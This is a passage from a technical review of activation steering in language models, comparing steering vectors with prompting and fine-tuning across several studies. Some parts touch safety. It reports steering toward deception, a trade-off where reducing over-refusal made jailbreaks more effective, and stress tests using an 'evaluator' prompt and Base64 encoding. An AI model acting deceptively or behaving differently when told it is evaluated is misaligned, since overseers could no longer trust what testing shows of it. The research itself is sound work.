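Steering with a strength of 1 therefore changes each token's score by its entry in the list Wv. Suppose a toy model has a stream of three numbers, and the rows of W are (2, 0, 0) for "Europe", (0, 2, 0) for "Asia" and (1, 1, 0) for "the". An activation of (1, 2, 0) produces scores of 2, 4 and 3, so the probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%. Adding v = (1, −1, 0) changes the scores to 4, 2 and 3, which raises the probability of "Europe" from 9% to 67%.

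Adding (0, 0, 5) changes nothing, because every row has a zero in the third place. A probe could still use the third number to tell European countries from Asian ones perfectly.

This calculation is exact at the last layer, apart from normalisation. At earlier layers it covers only part of the effect, because the stream carries v to the end and later layers also compute something from it. If one of those layers converted the third number into the first two, a push on the third number before that layer would work.

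*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) turns this idea into a test that requires no training. The test applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the activations of an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. The layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct token already gets the highest score.

Billa compared this measure with the effect of steering for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia. The steering vector for each concept was the difference between the mean activations for prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

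| Concept | Highest linear accessibility at any layer | Rank of the target word in Wv | Largest rise in its probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.41 | 3 | 19.8 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.21 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Mammal or bird | 0.42 | 8 | 13.2 |
| Day or night | 0.13 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 15,198 | 0.6 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.00 | 220,916 | 0.0 |

Across concepts, the rank correlation between highest accessibility and largest steering effect was 0.86–0.91 in five models. Even and odd numbers were an exception, because steering failed although the concept was fairly accessible. This exception supports the explanation, since the vector did not point toward the target word.

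These correlations make the measure look somewhat better than it is. Many concepts had an accessibility near zero and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation without testing whether the measure can rank the others. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, though it was 0.84–0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on 9 to 14 concepts. Accessibility was also low on prompts that the model answered wrongly, so it partly measures whether the model would produce the right word.

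The measure was more useful for choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was zero in the first 16 of 26 layers for five broader groups of tasks, including arithmetic and geography, while logistic regression reached more than 93% accuracy at every layer. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect, but at layer 22, a vector from "London" to "Paris" led the model to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

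This can't be a general rule about layers, because Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects on corrigibility and other behaviours near the middle of Llama 2. Those vectors probably work mainly through the computations of later layers, which Wv leaves out. The measure therefore suits steering toward a particular next word better than steering toward honesty or a writing style.

Billa found a correlation between concepts but did not show causation. Shafran and Geva provide more direct support. Their causal probes, which were trained to use only directions that affect the output, steered better than ordinary probes.

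### Activations from before and after the behaviour

The choice of activations is the explanation with the best causal evidence, because Ye and colleagues varied only the text and tokens the activations came from. Activations from just before a behaviour, when the model is preparing it, steered far better than those from finished answers, probably because activations from finished answers partly reflect what the model has already written.

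When a model answers in a particular style, it is still preparing more of that style as it writes, so its activations reflect both what it has written and what it is about to write. To separate these, Ye and colleagues used 16 tasks in which the work is finished once the answer appears, such as giving the antonym of "big". In all three models, activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over a text that contained it.

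They also tested why vectors averaged over a prompt and its finished answer sometimes work. They took the main direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from these vectors. Steering success fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 53% to 33% in Qwen and from 23% to 15% in Llama. So the vectors worked partly because they contained that direction, although something else in them also contributed.

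An activation from the right position also contains much that is unrelated to the behaviour. For example, a prompt might ask the model to mention dogs and end with the half-finished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last activation then represents the question about stress as well as the coming word "dog".

Ye and colleagues therefore ran the final question and half-finished answer again without the request and subtracted the resulting activation, a method they call tail subtraction. The table gives the share of steered answers that showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

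| Model | Average activation, nothing subtracted | Ordinary mean difference | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |

A better source of activations improved steering in every model but did not remove the gap between Gemma and Llama. Each reported figure is the best result over a range of layers and strengths, so a developer who fixed the layer and strength in advance would probably have less success.

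The experiments of Braun and colleagues seem to conflict with this finding. They made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors taken just before the answer letter were no better than those taken at the letter itself. However, they used one layer for every vector and mostly one strength, which may have suited some kinds better than others. Their test was also a choice between two letters, while most of the tasks in Ye and colleagues' study required free text, so that study is the better guide to steering free text.

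### Behaviours that resist steering

Some behaviours may be hard to steer however well a developer computes the vector. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the datasets where steering worked worst. Almost all had the same best layer as the other datasets, so a badly chosen layer did not cause the poor results.

Bas and Novak compared five groups of behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to produce each behaviour with either a steering vector or a prompt that described the role, and a judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed it. The table leaves out formatting, where the results varied widely.

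| Group | Example | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

When prompted, the model could imitate Marie Curie well, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why steering failed. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but is poor at bringing in specific knowledge. This is plausible, because a convincing imitation of her has to mention different facts at different points, and a constant push can't supply them.

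However, their own search over steering strengths ranked the categories differently. Archetypes and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Only public figures did worst in both comparisons, so the evidence for a general divide between dispositions and knowledge is weak.

Other studies also disagree on which kinds of behaviour are easy to steer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, steering succeeded in 7–15% of cases for surface features such as emojis, 13–30% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question, and 13–27% for personas and topics. The ranges cover different models and two kinds of vector.

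Surface features were the hardest group to steer in that study, but Subbiah and colleagues found bullet points among the easiest preferences. Even within formatting, Bas and Novak could steer double spacing but often couldn't steer capital letters. A developer can't yet tell from a description of a behaviour whether steering will work.

### Strengths that suit only some inputs

Steering can also fail when the vector's direction is right but its strength is wrong for the input. Suppose steering raises the score difference m by 0.5 for each unit of strength. The model then prefers the desired answer only at strengths above 4 for an input that starts at m = −2, and above 12 for one that starts at m = −6. If the text becomes incoherent above 8, no strength works for the second input, even though steering raises m at the same rate for both.

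Fan and colleagues sorted 1.4 million steered answers into three groups: those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it while still answering the prompt coherently, and those that no longer addressed the prompt properly. As steering strength increased, the first group became rarer and the third more common, so the share of successful answers, the second group, rose and then fell.

The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no visible effect to incoherent text. The prompt mattered too, but less. If one concept works at strengths from 2 to 6 and another from 8 to 10, testing both at the same strength would make at least one look unsteerable.

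Steering strength is one cause, since changing it while keeping the model, prompt and vector the same changes the outcome. But it can't explain anti-steerable inputs, where the vector shifts the output in the wrong direction, because increasing the strength generally makes the result worse.

Finding the right strength normally requires generating and judging complete answers at many settings. Fan and colleagues instead trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the outcome from the first few tokens:

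1. Generate up to six tokens with steering.
2. Run the same prompt and tokens through the model without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several tokens and layers, for example by how far steering moved them and how closely the movement follows the vector.
4. Use these comparisons to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong.

Because both runs contain the same tokens, any difference between the activations comes from steering. The classifier was scored by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the three outcomes, with 1 being a perfect score. For mean-difference vectors, it scored about 0.80 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. A search for good steering strengths guided by its predictions came close to the best possible results while generating far less text.

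SteerBoost predicts when steering will fail but doesn't explain why. At the steered layer, the activations in the steered and unsteered runs differ by the steering strength times the vector, so the classifier has access to the strength. Some of its success may come from detecting very strong steering, and it was most reliable at predicting answers that steering would ruin.

### What carries over between models

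If models represent a concept in similar ways, a direction from one should be useful in another, once it has been translated to account for the numbers in their activations not corresponding one to one. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models, the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would therefore fall to between 0.86 and 0.91. Steering vectors kept between 44% and 93% of their effect.

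Detection therefore transferred more evenly than steering. The models may represent the concepts similarly but differ in how later layers use them, or a small error in translation may harm steering more than it harms a probe. The transfer figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Measurements on one model can also predict which concepts can be steered in another. Billa found that a concept's linear accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted the steering effect in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, almost as well as each model's own accessibility did. A developer could therefore screen concepts on a small model before running a larger one, at least for single-word answers.

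It is still unclear why some models respond more strongly to steering than others. For DoLa, Da Silva and colleagues found a likely immediate cause. The method relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually from layer to layer, but in many models the right and wrong answers both gained probability suddenly at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers could not tell them apart. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task, but in one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect with fewer than 128 heads, about 10% of the total.

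The researchers looked for the cause of these differences in the number of layers, the number of heads, vocabulary size and other design features, but found no pattern. They also suspected the second stage of training that many recent models go through. But in OLMo, the only model whose intermediate versions they could examine, the sudden rise appeared long before that stage. They could not vary the training data while keeping everything else the same.

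Anti-steerable inputs are just as poorly understood. Answer formats account for some of them, and disagreement between training pairs predicts which datasets contain many, but neither shows in advance which questions will be anti-steerable. SteerBoost comes closest because it makes a prediction for each prompt. But it groups together all answers that lack the concept, so it can't distinguish steering that was too weak, which a developer could strengthen, from steering that moved the answer in the wrong direction.

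## What does steering damage, and does it beat prompting or fine-tuning?

A steering vector that moves every input in the intended direction can still make the model worse at something else. In one case, reducing over-refusal also made jailbreaks more effective. One reason is that the vector overlaps with other features, which can also make a user's preferences interfere with one another. Another is that a fixed vector acts on every token, including those where the text already has the desired property or doesn't need it.

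### How a push reaches other features

Suppose a toy model's activations each contain three numbers. Formality lies along d = (1, 0, 0) and wordiness along f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The activation h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a formality of 0 and a wordiness of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Adding 0.6d to h raises formality to 0.6 but also raises wordiness to 0.84.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for an activation that reaches the same formality and disturbs other features less. Their method, COAST, scales h and d to length 1. It then considers every activation x of length 1 whose cosine with d has a chosen value α, and picks the one with the least

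damage = (x − h)·Σ(x − h)

Ideally, this would be the squared change along each of the model's other features f, (f·(x − h))², averaged over those features. Nobody has a complete list of them, so COAST estimates Σ from ordinary text. The entry in row i and column j of Σ is the average product of the i-th and j-th activations. Moving in a direction where activations are usually large therefore incurs a large penalty.

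If moving h a given distance did the same damage in every direction, the best choice would be to rotate h straight toward d until the cosine between them reached α. The table compares the options in the toy model when wordiness is the only other feature that matters.

| Method | Steered activation | Formality | Wordiness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
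| Addition | (0.6, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Rotation | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Least damage | (0.6, 0.15, 0.79) | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1 |

The last option lowers the second number just enough to cancel the rise in wordiness. Real models have far too many features for exact cancellation, so COAST starts from the rotated activation and reduces the damage in small steps. Text generation with COAST was 0.9–4.0% slower than without steering.

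Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured general ability with six short benchmarks. At the same level of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition. But averaged over a range of strengths, COAST and simple rotation differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in steering success and 0.3 in accuracy, and neither was consistently ahead. The gain over addition therefore seems to come mostly from preserving the activation's length and fixing its final angle, with little from Σ. Fixing the angle also leaves an activation unchanged if it is already at that angle, whereas addition would push it further.

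In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage score and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. This supports the formula less than it appears to, because stronger steering lowers accuracy and also raises almost any measure of disturbance.

### Stress tests at a fixed strength

A developer can't retune a vector for every prompt that users send. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each method and model on separate data and kept it for all further tests. They compared four kinds of vector on eight behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. A vector has to meet three conditions:

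1. The average probability of the target answer is at least 70% and at least 15 points higher than without steering. Accuracy also rises by at least 5 points, and the results don't vary too much.
2. Accuracy on general tests falls by no more than 2 points.
3. In the worst stress test, the probability of the target answer is at least 80% of what it was before.

Side effects differed greatly between steering vectors, even between two that steered equally strongly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the mean difference and the weights of a linear probe each raised the probability of the refusing answer from 65% to 77%. Averaged over all eight behaviours, the mean difference changed accuracy on reading comprehension, general knowledge and science by at most 1 point, while the probe weights lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The main axis of the paired differences lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 points and made refusal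 slightly less likely. Accuracy fell much less in the 13-billion-parameter model.

For the stress tests, Ding and colleagues changed the prompts but not the questions' meaning. In separate tests, they told the model that an AI governance body was evaluating it, labelled the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or wrote the question in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with the mean difference.

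| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, evaluator prompt | Steered, numbered answers | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65% | 77% | 80% | 79% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67% | 75% | 86% | 77% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 66% | 61% | 61% | 50% |
| Gemma-7B | 42% | 58% | 62% | 56% | 48% |

The Base64 results are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the models probably couldn't decode the questions. If so, an unsteered model would do just as badly, and the test measures decoding more than steering. The other two changes, which are more informative, had little effect on refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. But the evaluator prompt lowered the probability of the target answer from 78% to 67% when Ding and colleagues steered the same model on hallucination.

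On refusal, the mean difference and the probe weights failed the first condition in all four models. Some failures were narrow. For example, the mean difference in Llama 2 7B Chat gained 12 points when it needed 15. Of the eight combinations, only the mean difference in Gemma-7B met the third condition. This pass means little because the probability fell from 58% to 48%, about the level of guessing, which still counts as keeping 83% of the original value.

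### AxBench and the case for prompting

Steering should also be compared with simply asking the model for the behaviour. Few-shot prompting had already scored higher than Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA. In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *AxBench*. They tested detection and steering in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using hundreds of concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The mean difference was the best method for detecting concepts.

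In the steering test, the models had to answer ordinary instructions and work the concept into the answer. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a perfect answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

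*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists these results beside those of two later methods, HyperSteer and the paper's own FLAS (flow-based activation steering). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single steering direction.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
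| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The best detector was therefore among the weakest ways to steer, and prompting beat every other method available at the time. HyperSteer, which trains a network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, scored slightly higher than prompting on concepts from its training data. On new concepts it scored lower than prompting, at 0.608 compared with 0.762 in the smaller model.

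FLAS replaces the single push with several smaller ones. At each step, a trained network v looks at the current activation h, the time t and a description c of the concept, and computes the next push:

new h = h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

N is the number of steps, normally three, and T sets the total strength. Because v depends on the activation, the steps can shift each token's activation differently. If v were constant, they would add up to ordinary additive steering.

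On new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 in the smaller model, well above prompting. In the larger model, it scored 1.113 against 1.091 for prompting, a difference that could be due to chance. With one step instead of three, FLAS still scored 0.837 in the smaller model, so taking several steps explains only part of its lead over prompting.

However, FLAS is far from low-shot. Jin and colleagues trained it on 16,000 concepts, and it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to outperform prompting. Its network has 98 million weights for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger.

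### Counting more kinds of damage

AxBench would not detect that a vector makes the model worse at maths if its answers stay fluent and relevant. The October 2026 suite by Yang and colleagues, also the source of the sample-efficiency results above, measures eleven side effects in the same two Gemma-2 models. It covers relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, maths, following detailed instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning.

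They divided each change by the full range of its measure, then averaged the eleven results. For example, a 0.2 drop in relevance on a scale from 0 to 2 counts as a loss of 0.1. In the larger model, A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, raised expression of the concept by 1.30 out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12.

No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompts without causing more damage. This conclusion doesn't depend much on counting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no steering method beat prompting on both expression and damage. With weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

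The table gives some of the relevance and fluency results for 50 concepts in the larger model. Changes are measured relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
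| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Probe weights | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the tailored prompts but did more damage, so it could suit a developer who needs a strong effect. However, its training uses those same prompts, because it learns to imitate their effect on the model. The mean difference had less than half the effect of FLAS and lost almost as much relevance. FLAS did worse than the tailored prompts here, probably because Yang and colleagues trained it on only 500 concepts.

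Damage also depended on the language of the request, so testing only in English would miss some of it. In the smaller model, steering with the mean difference expressed concepts about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58.

At low strength, some vectors slightly raised scores on general knowledge, an unrelated ability. The gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. A random disturbance should do equal harm in both directions, so this result supports the explanation that features overlap.

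The comparison puts simple steering vectors at some disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method in both models. They also used one strength per method for all concepts, although the best strength varies widely between concepts. They computed the mean difference from finished responses, which Ye and colleagues found to be a poor source of steering vectors. A developer could do better by tuning a vector for one concept, but that takes more work than writing a prompt.

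### Steering, prompting and both together in summaries

AxBench tests steering toward specific content, but developers often want to change a general property such as tone. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested such changes in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, toward or away from a topic, positive sentiment, simple language and toxicity. Most of the steering vectors were mean differences from 100 contrastive pairs. For prompting, they added a short phrase to the request, such as an instruction to use simple language.

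Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting had almost no effect on quality.

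Steering affected quality once its strength passed a certain point. An AI judge scored a sample of summaries from 0 to 1, and the pattern in simplicity suggests they came from steering toward simple language.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
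| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A steering strength of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they got, with almost no damage. Raising it to 2 made them slightly less simple and cut fluency by more than half. The same strength can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on how much further the property can change.

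As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that was not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability. They are more dangerous than repetition because the summary still reads well.

Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance between shifting sentiment and limiting damage to the text. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted average sentiment by about 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to produce the same shift. At equal strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone, so its advantage comes from needing less strength.

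Braun and colleagues also tried to avoid unnecessary steering by skipping the vector at any token where the activation was already further along it than the average positive training example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control, so some of the skipped steering must have been useful.

Their results conflict less with those of AxBench than it may seem. As with the writing preferences above, applying the same steering throughout a text suits properties of the whole text better than the particular content that AxBench tests. They also compared steering with short, generic prompts, and more careful prompts might have matched it even in small models.

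### What a vector offers and what it costs

A developer can set a steering vector's strength to any value, including a negative one. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "much" simpler language, but the developer can't control how much those words change the output. Fine-tuned models don't normally have a strength setting either.

Unlike a prompt, a vector also adds no text for the model to process and keep in its context. For Llama 3.1 8B, a vector at one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a company could store one for every user, while a fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. But FLAS, which did best on AxBench, needs a trained network of roughly 200 megabytes for the smaller Gemma model. The same network works for every concept.

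Apart from the need for access to the weights, the main drawback of steering is that a vector needs tuning for each model. Ding and colleagues chose layer 13, 14 or 17, depending on the model. A strength of 1 worked for the mean-difference vector in every model, but for their other vectors they chose 20 in three models and 2 in Gemma-7B. A developer can at least try the same prompt in a new model without choosing a layer or strength.

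Fine-tuning takes more computation than steering and doesn't reliably work better. On AxBench, LoRA scored above steering with the mean difference but below prompting. Fine-tuning for honesty worked better than steering in one Qwen model and worse in another. After steering or fine-tuning a model, the developer has to retest its general ability in the languages and on the tasks that users will bring.
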